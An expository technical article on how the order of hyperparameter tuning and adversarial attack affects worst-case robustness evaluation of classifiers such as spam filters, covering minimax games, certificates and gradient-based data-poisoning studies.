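# Hyperparameter Tuning and Attack Selection in Worst-Case Robustness Evaluation of Learning Algorithms

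## What is being measured when a learner's robustness is tested?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when its data differ from what its builders expected. Worst-case robustness concerns how badly the system can fail when an adversary picks the disturbance within a stated limit, regardless of how often it fails on ordinary disturbances. This matters for security, because spammers and fraudsters choose their inputs, but it also matters where nobody is attacking, because random testing can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, though a deliberate search may do much better.

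In most robustness tests, an engineer chooses the configuration of a learning algorithm, trains a model with it, and then attacks the trained model. The result measures the robustness of that model, but not necessarily that of the procedure that produced it.

### A model and the learner behind it

Take a filter that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Each message becomes a list of numbers $x$, for instance word counts. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

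$$P(\text{spam}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ are the model's parameters. Training searches for the values that make the labels of the $n$ training messages most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P(y_i\mid x_i;w,b)\;+\;\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The last term is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets the penalty's strength. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the weights can fit chance patterns in the training messages. A very large $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to zero, so the filter's output hardly varies from one message to the next.

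The strength $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, meaning that a person or program fixes it before training starts. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe hyperparameters as inputs to the algorithm and parameters as its outputs. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write training as a function $A$ that takes a data set $D$ and a setting $\lambda$ and returns a model, $h_\lambda=A(D,\lambda)$.

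In practice, the setting usually comes from data too. Bischl and colleagues therefore also describe a "self-tuning" learner, which takes only data as input, searches for a good $\lambda$, and then trains a final model with that setting. In this wide sense, the learner is the whole procedure that turns data into a model, and the tuning rule, $T$, is the step that picks the setting. A finished spam filter is one output of a learner. If the same learner is given different data, both $\lambda$ and $w$ may change.

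Tuning can decide which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and co-workers tuned seven hyperparameters of a logistic regression that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks that were then the state of the art. It did well partly because the search included how text was converted to numbers, which other researchers had fixed in advance. A comparison between two algorithms is therefore partly a comparison of how they were tuned, and there is no reason to expect robustness comparisons to be different.

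### How a hyperparameter gets its value

Choosing $\lambda$ requires data that were not used to fit the weights. As Franceschi and colleagues point out, minimising the training objective over $w$ and $\lambda$ together would always give the smallest $\lambda$ allowed, whatever the data, because the penalty can only add to the objective.

The simplest arrangement is hold-out validation. The engineer sets aside some examples as a validation set $V$, trains one model per candidate setting on the rest, and keeps the setting whose model makes the fewest errors on $V$:

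$$\hat\lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda}\;\text{error}_V\big(A(D,\lambda)\big)$$

With few examples, a single split gives a noisy estimate of the error. Cross-validation reduces the noise by cutting the data into $k$ parts, training $k$ times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the errors on the held-out parts. Bischl and colleagues recommend five or ten parts for data sets of roughly 500 to 50,000 examples, and say a single hold-out split is often enough for larger ones.

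The candidates come from a search. Grid search tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter, while random search draws combinations at random. The difference grows with the number of hyperparameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 60 trials and six hyperparameters, where a grid can test about two values of each hyperparameter and random search tests 60 different values of each. If only one or two of the six matter much, which is common, random search covers those far more finely.

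Engineers often train a neural network in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and stop when the error on the validation set no longer falls. This practice, called early stopping, is a form of hyperparameter tuning because it uses validation data to choose the number of epochs. Engineers who report no tuning may well have tuned the number of epochs this way.

Validation error is a poor estimate of error on new data, because the engineer picked the setting that made it small. Bischl and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and guesses between two equally common labels. Its true error is 50% under every setting. If the engineer tries enough settings, one of them will have a validation error below 50% by luck, and the lowest error tends to fall as more settings are tried. Engineers therefore usually estimate the final error on a third portion of the data,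 a test set used in neither training nor tuning.

All of this guards against chance, but it assumes that the validation examples are representative of the data the model will meet, and an adversary may have made them unrepresentative. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) note in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that cross-validation draws its validation parts from the same pool as its training parts. If an attacker has planted examples in that pool, they appear in both parts of every split, and the engineer chooses $\lambda$ partly by how well each model fits the attacker's examples.

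Their own experiments rely on a trusted validation set, a small held-out collection that the attacker may know in full but cannot alter. They argue that such a set is often available, since an organisation can usually vouch for a few of its data sources, if not all. They add that a trusted set of limited quality may also limit the model. For example, a few hundred verified emails from one office may not represent the mail of a whole country.

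### Where an attacker can reach the system

An evaluation has to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Security researchers call this a threat model, and a claim of robustness is hard to test without one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they occur. Three kinds of attack from its taxonomy matter most for the relation between tuning and attack.

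Test-time attacks, which NIST calls evasion, alter a model's inputs and leave the model unchanged. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an ordinary input $x$ but receives a different prediction. Its examples are a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after imperceptible noise is added, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Real attackers can use cruder methods. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

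In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and the learner, running normally, produces a worse model. NIST traces the first cases to a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters. Some attackers want to raise the overall error rate. Others want the model to misclassify a few particular inputs, or want to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers the attacker's chosen label whenever it appears.

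The third setting is federated training, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together. Each client computes an update to the model on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. A malicious client can send any numbers as its update, which gives it more direct control over the parameters than poisoning training examples would. The server must still choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), but the clients hold much of the data that could inform the choice.

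Robustness evaluations conventionally assume the worst about what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the same assumption for poisoning in order to expose the worst case, though they concede that it is unrealistic in most cases. The assumption is ambiguous, because an attacker may know that $\lambda$ is 0.1, or may know the rule $T$ that would choose a new $\lambda$ if the data changed. This difference matters little for attacks on a finished model, but it can matter a great deal for poisoning, which changes the data the learner will use to choose $\lambda$.

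### An attack bounds the worst case from one side, a certificate from the other

For a finished model $h$ under test-time attack, one standard measure of the worst case is the expected loss when every input suffers its most harmful permitted change:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon}L\big(h(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and $d$ is a distance between inputs. Average error is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples. Carlini and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty of the field to the maximum inside the brackets, because for most models nobody can compute it exactly. Researchers approach it in two ways.

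One way to estimate the worst case is to attack the model. Any harmful input the attack finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but failing to find one proves much less. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an attack as a search procedure that may have missed a better perturbation because the optimisation behaved badly, the attack was too weak, or the model masked its gradients. Gradient masking matters because most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient without removing the harmful inputs, so the attack misses them and the model looks safe. A weak attack therefore overstates robustness, and this error has been common. NIST notes the field's history of defences that passed weak tests and were then broken by more powerful attacks.

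The other direction is proof. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines certified robustness as a guarantee that the prediction stays the same for every perturbation within a given region around an input. More broadly, a certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction or push the error above a bound. It owes nothing to the skill of any attacker. Together the two kinds of evidence bracket the truth:

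$$\text{error under the best attack found}\;\le\;\text{true worst-case error}\;\le\;\text{certified bound on the error}$$

Certificates are conservative, so a loose one understates robustness. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which studies models that predict quantities, compares the certified radius for each of 82 test inputs with the radius at which an optimiser found a harmful change. The second radius was on average 3.4 times the first. The true radius lies between the two, so the certificates understated it by at most that factor on average. Part of the gap may exist because the optimiser missed a closer harmful input.

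The spam filter is a rare case in which the two sides meet. A logistic regression changes its label at the boundary $w^\top x+b=0$, and the distance from a message to that boundary is

$$r(x)=\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

No smaller change can flip the label, but a slightly larger one can, so the best attack and the tightest certificate give the same threshold. The filter is therefore a useful example of what a perfect certificate does not answer.

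### A certified filter with a corrupted setting

Suppose a mail provider trains the filter on clean data but tunes $\lambda$ on 1,000 messages that users have reported and labelled. Of these, 700 are legitimate, 100 are spam with the right label, and 200 are spam that a spammer has reported as legitimate. On this validation set, a filter that recognised all spam would make 200 errors, while one that let everything through would make only 100. A large enough $\lambda$ produces the second filter. It shrinks the weights almost to nothing, so the intercept determines the label, and because most training mail is legitimate, every message is labelled "legitimate". The tuning rule, working as intended, therefore picks the large $\lambda$.

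The provider then certifies the model. Since $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is close to zero, $r(x)$ is very large, and the provider can prove that no plausible edit will change the label of any message in the inbox. The proof is correct, but the spammer can now get messages through without editing them.

A clean test set would expose such a crude trick, because the filter catches no spam. A spammer who changed $\lambda$ by a factor of three would be much harder to detect, and the certificate would be just as valid. It covers every permitted change to $x$ with $w$ and $b$ fixed. The spammer changed the validation labels, which changed $\lambda$ and in turn $w$ and $b$, before there was a model to certify. To bound that influence, the provider would have to consider every set of reports the spammer could have filed and rerun the tuning rule on each. The bound would then depend on whether the provider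 chooses $\lambda$ before or after the spammer acts, and on what each knows about the other.

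## How does the order of tuning and attack change the worst case?

The false reports in the spam example worked only because the spammer filed them before the provider chose $\lambda$.

To compare the possible orders, let $h$ now be a hyperparameter setting rather than a finished model, and let $a$ be an attack from a stated list that includes doing nothing. Let $L(h,a)$ be the model's error rate when the learner trains with $h$ and the attacker carries out $a$. To compute $L(h,a)$ for a poisoning attack, an evaluator alters the training data, trains with $h$ and measures the error rate on clean test data. For a test-time attack, the evaluator trains with $h$ on clean data and measures the error rate on altered test inputs.

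### One formula for the whole learner

A learner that tunes has no single $h$. Write $T(a)$ for the setting that its tuning rule picks when it runs after attack $a$. The pipeline worst case is then

$$\max_a L\big(T(a),a\big)$$

The attack appears twice because it can do harm in two ways. It can damage the model that a given setting produces, and it can change the setting. Three special tuning rules turn this formula into three other measures of the worst case:

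| Tuning rule | Resulting measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick $h_0$, the best setting on clean data | Fixed-setting worst case | $\max_a L(h_0,a)$ |
| Always pick the one setting whose worst attack is mildest | Committed worst case | $\min_h\max_a L(h,a)$ |
| After each attack, pick the setting that is truly best | Retuned worst case | $\max_a\min_h L(h,a)$ |

The first two rules pick the same setting whatever the attacker does. The learner chooses that setting in advance, considering only clean data under the first rule and the whole list of attacks under the second. The third rule requires the true error of every setting after every attack, which no real validation set can provide.

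With a given list of settings and attacks, no tuning rule can bring the pipeline worst case below the retuned worst case. For any rule $T$ and any attack $a$, $L(T(a),a)\ge\min_h L(h,a)$, because the minimum is taken over every setting the rule could pick. Taking the maximum over attacks on both sides keeps the inequality.

For a test-time attack on a finished model, $T(a)$ is the same for every $a$, so an engineer who attacks that model as hard as possible measures the right quantity. The order matters when the attacker poisons the training data, or when the owner keeps retuning in response to attacks, as spam-filter operators do.

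### Five answers from one table

Suppose a mail provider has three candidate settings for its filter, and a spammer has two ways to poison the training mail. The error rates below, in percent, are invented.

| Setting | No attack | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Strong penalty | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| Poor third setting | 20 | 45 | 35 |

On clean data the weak penalty is best, with 5% error. A spammer who knows that the provider will use it chooses attack 1, which causes 40% error rather than 25%, so the fixed-setting worst case is 40%. This worst case applies to a provider that tuned $\lambda$ once, on mail it trusted, and has since retrained the filter on new mail without retuning $\lambda$.

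Suppose the provider retunes after attack 1, with a trusted validation set large enough to rank the settings correctly. It switches to the strong penalty, and the error falls to 18%. An evaluator would report this figure after building poisoned data against the weak penalty and replaying it against a learner that retunes. If $a_0$ is the worst attack against $h_0$, the error under the replayed attack is $\min_h L(h,a_0)$. The figure is correct if the spammer does not know that the provider retunes, or cannot change the attack.

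A spammer who expects the retuning should use attack 2. The provider's best reply is to keep the weak penalty, which leaves an error of 25%. The error would be 18% under attack 1 and 5% with no attack, so the retuned worst case is 25%. This figure applies to a provider that sees the effects of the attack before it chooses and has good enough trusted data to choose well. Attack 2 is weaker than attack 1 against the fixed setting but stronger against a learner that retunes, so an evaluator who optimises the attack against the fixed setting and then lets the learner retune will miss it, however good the optimiser is.

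A provider that cannot retune, perhaps because its filter ships inside a device that rarely receives updates, has to compare the highest error in each row. These are 40%, 30% and 45%, so it should choose the strong penalty, which has a worst case of 30%. Its error when nobody attacks is then 15% instead of 5%, a difference that the worst-case figure leaves out.

The last case is the one from the false reports. The spammer poisons the training mail with attack 1 and also corrupts the validation mail, so that the third setting looks best. That setting is worse than the strong penalty in every column, and no well-informed provider would choose it. The tuning rule has only the corrupted validation mail to go on, however, and the error is 45%. This is the highest number in the table and a ceiling for every tuning rule:

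$$\max_a\min_h L(h,a)\;\le\;\max_a L\big(T(a),a\big)\;\le\;\max_a\max_h L(h,a)$$

Real tuning rules have worst cases between 25% and 45% in this example. A provider whose trusted set is too small to tell 25% from 30% might wrongly pick the strong penalty under attack 2. If it chooses correctly otherwise, its pipeline worst case is 30%, so retuning gains nothing over a good commitment. If its validation data are also poisoned and it keeps the weak penalty under attack 1, its pipeline worst case is at least 40%.

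### Why a well-informed learner prefers to choose second

The provider's worst case is 25% if it chooses after the spammer and 30% if it chooses before. The direction of this difference is the same in every such table. For any setting $h'$ and any attack $a'$,

$$\min_h L(h,a')\;\le\;L(h',a')\;\le\;\max_a L(h',a)$$

The left end does not depend on $h'$ and the right end does not depend on $a'$, so the inequality survives when $a'$ makes the left end as large as possible and $h'$ makes the right end as small as possible:

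$$\max_a\min_h L(h,a)\;\le\;\min_h\max_a L(h,a)$$

The committed worst case is in turn no higher than the fixed-setting one, because $h_0$ is one of the settings the learner could have committed to. The replayed attack gives the lowest value, because the retuned worst case is a maximum over a set of attacks that includes it. The values in the example are therefore ordered 18, 25, 30, 40. In other tables some of the values may be equal, but the order is never reversed.

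All of this assumes that the learner who chooses second picks the truly best setting. Choosing second is an advantage only if the information gained by waiting is sound. The provider with corrupted validation mail also chose second, and ended up with 45% when it could have had 30% by committing to a setting in advance.

### When the order makes no difference

The retuned and committed worst cases are equal if the table has a saddle point, a pair $(h^*,a^*)$ in which $h^*$ is the best setting against $a^*$ and $a^*$ is the worst attack against $h^*$. The error for such a pair is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column. The spam table has no saddle point. If the strong penalty's error under attack 2 were 24% instead of 30%, that entry would be a saddle point and both worst cases would be 24%. The provider could then announce its setting in advance without raising its worst-case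 error.

Randomising creates a saddle point where the table has none. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, restates the classic result, von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a game with finitely many options where one side's loss is the other's gain, it implies that the order stops mattering once both sides may choose probabilities over their options and care about the average outcome. Suppose the provider draws the weak penalty with probability 4/9 and the strong one with probability 5/9. The expected error is then

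$$\tfrac49\cdot 40+\tfrac59\cdot 18\approx 27.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac49\cdot 25+\tfrac59\cdot 30\approx 27.8$$

percent under attacks 1 and 2. The spammer can hold the error at that level by using attack 1 with probability 5/27 and attack 2 otherwise. Randomising thus lowers what the provider can guarantee from 30% to 27.8%, on average.

The guarantee holds only if the spammer doesn't know the result of the draw. A spammer who learns it will use attack 1 against the weak penalty and attack 2 against the strong one, which raises the expected error to 34.4%, higher than if the provider had openly committed to the strong penalty. With poisoning, the provider can easily keep the result secret by making the draw after the poisoned mail has arrived, and it doesn't need trusted data to do this. With a deployed filter, spammers may be able to work out the setting by sending test messages.

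For choices that vary continuously, such as $\lambda$, Sion proved a more general theorem. Both sides must choose from sets that are convex (any point between two options is also an option) and compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges). The error must be quasi-convex in the learner's choice, meaning that the choices with an error below any given level form a convex set. It must also be quasi-concave in the attacker's choice, meaning that the choices with an error above any given level form a convex set. Finally, the error must be continuous in a mild sense. Any function that is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the attacker's meets the quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity conditions.

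Small violations of the theorem's conditions can create a large gap between the two orders. In Sion's own example, each side picks a number from 0 to 1. The error is 0 if the learner picks exactly 0 against an attacker in the lower half, or exactly 1 against an attacker in the upper half, and it is 1 otherwise. A learner who chooses second always has an error of 0, but the attacker can always force an error of 1 on a learner who chooses first. Only the continuity condition fails. The order can also matter when the error is smooth, as with $(h-a)^2$ on the same range. A learner who chooses second copies the attacker and has no error, while one who chooses first does best at the midpoint and risks an error of 1/4. This function is bowl-shaped in $h$, as the theorem requires, but also in $a$, where the theorem requires a dome.

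Adversarial learning tends to have the same defect. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that if the attacker's loss is the learner's loss with the sign reversed, the two cannot both be convex unless they are linear. The spam filter's logistic loss is convex in its score, so a spammer who changes the score to increase the loss is maximizing a convex function. Neural networks add further violations because their loss is not convex in the weights and some hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, take only whole values. The two orders are therefore not guaranteed to give the same worst case, although they may.

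A best commitment can still exist without a saddle point. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models training a network against adversarial examples as a game in which the learner fixes the weights first. A game played in this order has an equilibrium whenever the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, even without convexity or concavity.

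The distinction affects how to read published formulas. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write their poisoning problem as a minimum over hyperparameters of a maximum over poisoned data, which is the committed order, although they have in mind a learner that tunes after the poisoning. Their method updates both the hyperparameters and the poisoned data by gradient steps and seeks a saddle point. They acknowledge that the problem is generally non-convex and that the solutions may be suboptimal, so the error they find may not equal the committed or the retuned worst case.

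### Who leads and who follows

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice and the other, the follower, responds. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines the game so that the follower can use full knowledge of the leader's choice. Researchers who applied the idea to spam filters disagreed about which side should lead, and so, in effect, about which of the worst cases above is the realistic one.

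An early model, in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), has a fixed sequence of moves. It starts with an ordinary filter trained as though nobody were attacking it. The spammer then finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets each message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Finally, the provider computes the best filter against those changes. Dalvi and colleagues chose this sequence partly because they could not feasibly compute a full equilibrium, as the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. In their spam experiments, the adapted filter could greatly outperform the ordinary one. But they assume that the spammer thinks the filter is unaware of any attack, so the adapted filter faces an attack aimed at the ordinary filter, which is the replayed attack (18%) in the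 table.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) make this criticism of Dalvi and colleagues in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*. In their game, the attacker moves first, anticipating how the classifier's operator will respond. Their example is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. The attacker sends fewer emails, the operator lowers the threshold, and they stop when sending even fewer would not benefit the attacker and a lower threshold would flag too many innocent machines. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues write that their game "mimics the parameter tuning action", because the operator adjusts the classifier after seeing the data change. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the outcome is the worst case after retuning.

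They add a useful refinement. The operator chooses which attributes to monitor before the game starts, and only the classifier's parameters change afterwards. With $s$ for the set of attributes and exactly opposed interests, the quantity of interest becomes

$$\min_s\max_a\min_h L(s,h,a)$$

In many real learners, some settings stay fixed while others are retuned. For example, an organisation may keep one architecture for years but retune the learning rate every week. In their simulations, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that an attribute that works well at the start may not be effective in the long run. This is a reason to judge the settings that rarely change by the error that remains after attack and retuning.

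Brückner and Scheffer (2011) object that an attacker who reveals the attack first "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem". In their model the provider leads by committing to the weights $w$, and the senders of email respond with whatever change to their messages suits them best. If $B(w)$ is the set of those best responses and $C$ is the provider's cost, the provider solves

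$$\min_w\;\max_{D'\in B(w)} C(w,D')$$

The maximum here covers only responses that benefit the senders, while the committed worst case covers every possible attack. A spammer, for example, wants messages delivered and gains nothing from getting a newsletter blocked.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the model on four collections of email, training on 400 old messages at a time and testing on later mail in chronological order. A version with a profit-seeking sender beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 statistically significant comparisons and lost 5. Against a version that treated the sender as a pure saboteur, it won 48 and lost 9, so assuming the worst reduced performance on real mail. However, the later mail was not an attack on these filters, so the results are only weak evidence about the worst case. Although the weights were trained to anticipate the sender's response, Brückner and Scheffer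 tuned the regularisation strengths by five-fold cross-validation on the old messages, which does not account for that response.

A third possibility is that neither side sees the other's choice. The same two authors studied this case in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, this is a saddle point. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) found a flaw in the earlier proof that the equilibrium is unique and replaced the theorem. They show that an equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, both sides' losses are convex and their options form compact convex sets. Even then there may be several equilibria, and if the two sides aim for different ones, the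 result may be arbitrarily bad for either.

For Brückner and colleagues, the right order depends on the application. They argue that a committed learner facing a fully informed attacker is usually a pessimistic approximation, because email providers do not publish their filters. By contrast, *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) calls the leader-follower model the natural one for security, where analysts assume that attackers observe the defender's strategy. In its example, a ranger predicts where elephants will be and commits to patrols, and the poachers know both the patrols and the elephants' true locations. In poisoning, the attacker ordinarily moves first, since the poisoned data must arrive before the learner trains on them, although Brückner and Scheffer found this order unnatural.

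Later work extends the leader-follower model in two ways relevant to tuning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on models whose deployment changes the data they will meet, and relates it to Stackelberg games by treating the model's weights as the leader's move and the resulting data as the follower's response. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) considers a leader who does not know the follower's aims and learns what to commit to by observing responses. The follower can respond as if it had other aims, and so lead the leader to a commitment that suits the follower. The paper shows that the follower can always compute nearly optimal false aims in the learning scenarios it studies. A provider that tunes its filter on attacks it has observed is in a similar position to the leader, and the 45% in the table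 shows how much harm a successful deception of this kind could do.

### When separate evaluation errs, and in which direction

Separate evaluation chooses the hyperparameters and the attack in steps that are not adjusted to each other. It usually tunes the hyperparameters on clean data, freezes them at $h_0$, and then searches for the worst attack, which gives $F=\max_a L(h_0,a)$. Whether $F$ is too high or too low depends on which hyperparameters the real tuning rule would choose after an attack.

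$F$ is too high, and so understates robustness, exactly when $L(T(a),a)<F$ for every attack $a$ on the list. The tuning rule must therefore move away from $h_0$ under each attack that would reach $F$ at $h_0$, and must not move to a setting that reaches or exceeds $F$ under any other attack. The provider with a good trusted validation set meets this condition, since its true worst case is 25% and the reported one is 40%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues are referring to this case when they call evaluations with constant hyperparameters "overly pessimistic".

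$F$ is too low, and so overstates robustness, exactly when $L(T(a),a)>F$ for at least one attack $a$. Since no attack on $h_0$ can exceed $F$, such an attack must make the rule choose a different setting that performs worse under that attack. This happens to the provider with corrupted validation mail, where $L(T(a),a)$ is 45% and $F$ is 40%. If the rule picks $h_0$ under every attack, $F$ is correct.

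Replaying a stored attack after retuning can never overstate the pipeline worst case, because the replayed error $L(T(a_0),a_0)$ is one of the values over which that worst case takes its maximum. It overstates robustness whenever some other attack would do more harm to the retuned learner. Researchers have made a related mistake with defences against test-time attacks because of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Using attacks adapted to the defences, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

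These statements assume that the evaluator finds the true maximum over attacks, which is rarely certain. An evaluator who fixed the weak penalty and overlooked attack 1 would report 25%, the same as the retuned worst case. The two errors cancel in this table because fixing the penalty makes the figure too high and missing the attack makes it too low.

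## Does retuning protect a learner from poisoned training data?

A learner that retunes on trusted data after a poisoning attack can end up with a lower error than one that keeps its old setting. The main experiments come from a single research group, which published three versions of its study. In all three, the error rose much less under attack when the learner retuned its penalty on trusted data than when it kept a penalty tuned on clean data. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that takes the learner's tuning into account. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter account limited to logistic regression. The 2023 paper by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, already mentioned for its trusted validation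 set, has the largest experiments.

### Feature selection with a constant penalty

The group was responding to an earlier, more discouraging result from *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), which examined whether an attacker can control which features a classifier relies on. Security classifiers often start with a long list of possible features and keep the useful ones. One common method, LASSO, adds an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression uses the L2 penalty from the spam example, and the elastic net combines both penalties.

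The attacker in this study adds points to the training data. Their labels are fixed, but the attacker can adjust their features, and does so by following the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(\hat y_j,f(\hat x_j)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where the sum runs over the attacker's own clean examples, $\Omega$ is the penalty term, and $f$ is the model that results from training on the clean and poisoned data together. Whenever the attacker moves a point, the weights $w$ change. The strength $\lambda$ is a constant.

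Xiao and colleagues poisoned the training data of a detector of malicious PDF files that counts 114 keywords. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random splits. Adding 75 poisoned files, 20% of the resulting training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less damage. With under 5% poison, the features LASSO selected matched its original selection hardly better than a random draw would. They suggest that an L1 penalty makes a model less sensitive to random variation but adds some bias, which leaves it vulnerable to poisoning because poisoning is a systematic bias.

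Regularisation therefore looked like a poor defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues objected that the experiment used the same $\lambda$ however much poison the data contained, but the original paper is unclear on this. Xiao and colleagues write that they kept the best value "over the entire regularization path", meaning the full range of $\lambda$, but do not say whether they repeated the search after poisoning. If they did not, their 20% is an estimate of the worst case for a learner that keeps $\lambda$ fixed, and one that retunes might do better.

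### Poison and penalty in one problem

To model such a learner, let $P$ be the poisoned examples and $D$ the clean training data. Training gives the weights

$$w^*(\lambda,P)=\arg\min_w\;L(D\cup P;\lambda,w)$$

The learner wants a low loss $V$ on its trusted validation set. The attacker wants a high value of some loss $A$, measured on whichever examples the attacker cares about. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues state both aims together:

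$$\min_\lambda V\big(w^*(\lambda,P)\big),\qquad \max_P A\big(w^*(\lambda,P)\big)$$

This is a bilevel problem, because the two outer choices depend on the solution of an inner one, the training of the model. It covers an attacker who wants one customer's messages blocked as well as one who wants general failure. For general failure the authors let the attacker use the learner's own validation loss, so $A=V$, and the two aims merge into a minimax problem:

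$$\min_\lambda\max_P V\big(w^*(\lambda,P)\big)$$

All the experiments in the three papers use this special case.

A small invented example shows what retuning can and cannot do here. A courier firm estimates its average delivery time $w$ from past records, some of which an attacker can alter. It minimises half the average squared error plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, which gives

$$w^*=\frac{m}{1+\lambda}$$

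where $m$ is the average of the training records. A few trusted records show that the true average is 10 minutes, so, apart from a constant, $V=\tfrac12(w-10)^2$. Suppose the attacker can move $m$ anywhere between 8 and 12.

If the firm keeps $\lambda=0$, the attacker can cause an error of 2 minutes in either direction. If the firm retunes, an attack that raises $m$ to 12 causes no error, because $\lambda=0.2$ brings the estimate back to 10. But an attack that lowers $m$ to 8 still causes an error of 2 minutes, because a penalty can only shrink the estimate and the firm's best choice is $\lambda=0$. The worst-case error is therefore the same with or without retuning. An evaluator who built the upward attack against the fixed setting and then let the firm retune would report an error of zero.

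Retuning therefore helps only if the hyperparameter can undo the kind of damage the attacker does. An L2 penalty can undo damage that makes the weights too large, as the poison did to the unpenalised models in the group's experiments.

### Following the gradient through training

In the courier example, anyone can find the best attack by inspection. With images, the attacker has to choose hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and solving the bilevel problem exactly is impractical. The problem is strongly NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. The group instead uses hypergradients, which are gradients of the outer objective. They measure how the validation loss after retraining changes when a poisoned pixel or the penalty changes slightly.

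One way to compute a hypergradient relies on the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero once training has finished. It must still be zero after a small change to $P$ and retraining, so the weights have to shift by just enough to cancel the effect of the change. The implicit function theorem turns this into a formula:

$$\nabla_P V=-\big(\nabla_P\nabla_w L\big)^\top\big(\nabla_w^2L\big)^{-1}\nabla_w V$$

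The factors, from right to left, give the effect of the weights on the validation loss, the effect of a push on the weights, and the size of the poison's push. Replacing $P$ with $\lambda$ gives the hypergradient for the penalty. In the courier example, with $m=12$ and $\lambda=0$, the formula gives $dV/dm=2$ and $dV/d\lambda=-24$, so the attacker should raise $m$ further and the firm should raise $\lambda$.

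The middle factor, the inverse of the Hessian, is hard to compute. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. The largest network in the 2023 experiments has 198,785 weights, so its Hessian has about 40 billion entries. An evaluator can avoid writing it down by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the Hessian and a vector. The product with a vector $v$ equals the gradient of $v^\top\nabla_wL$ and takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Training must still converge first, because the formula holds only when the training gradient is zero.

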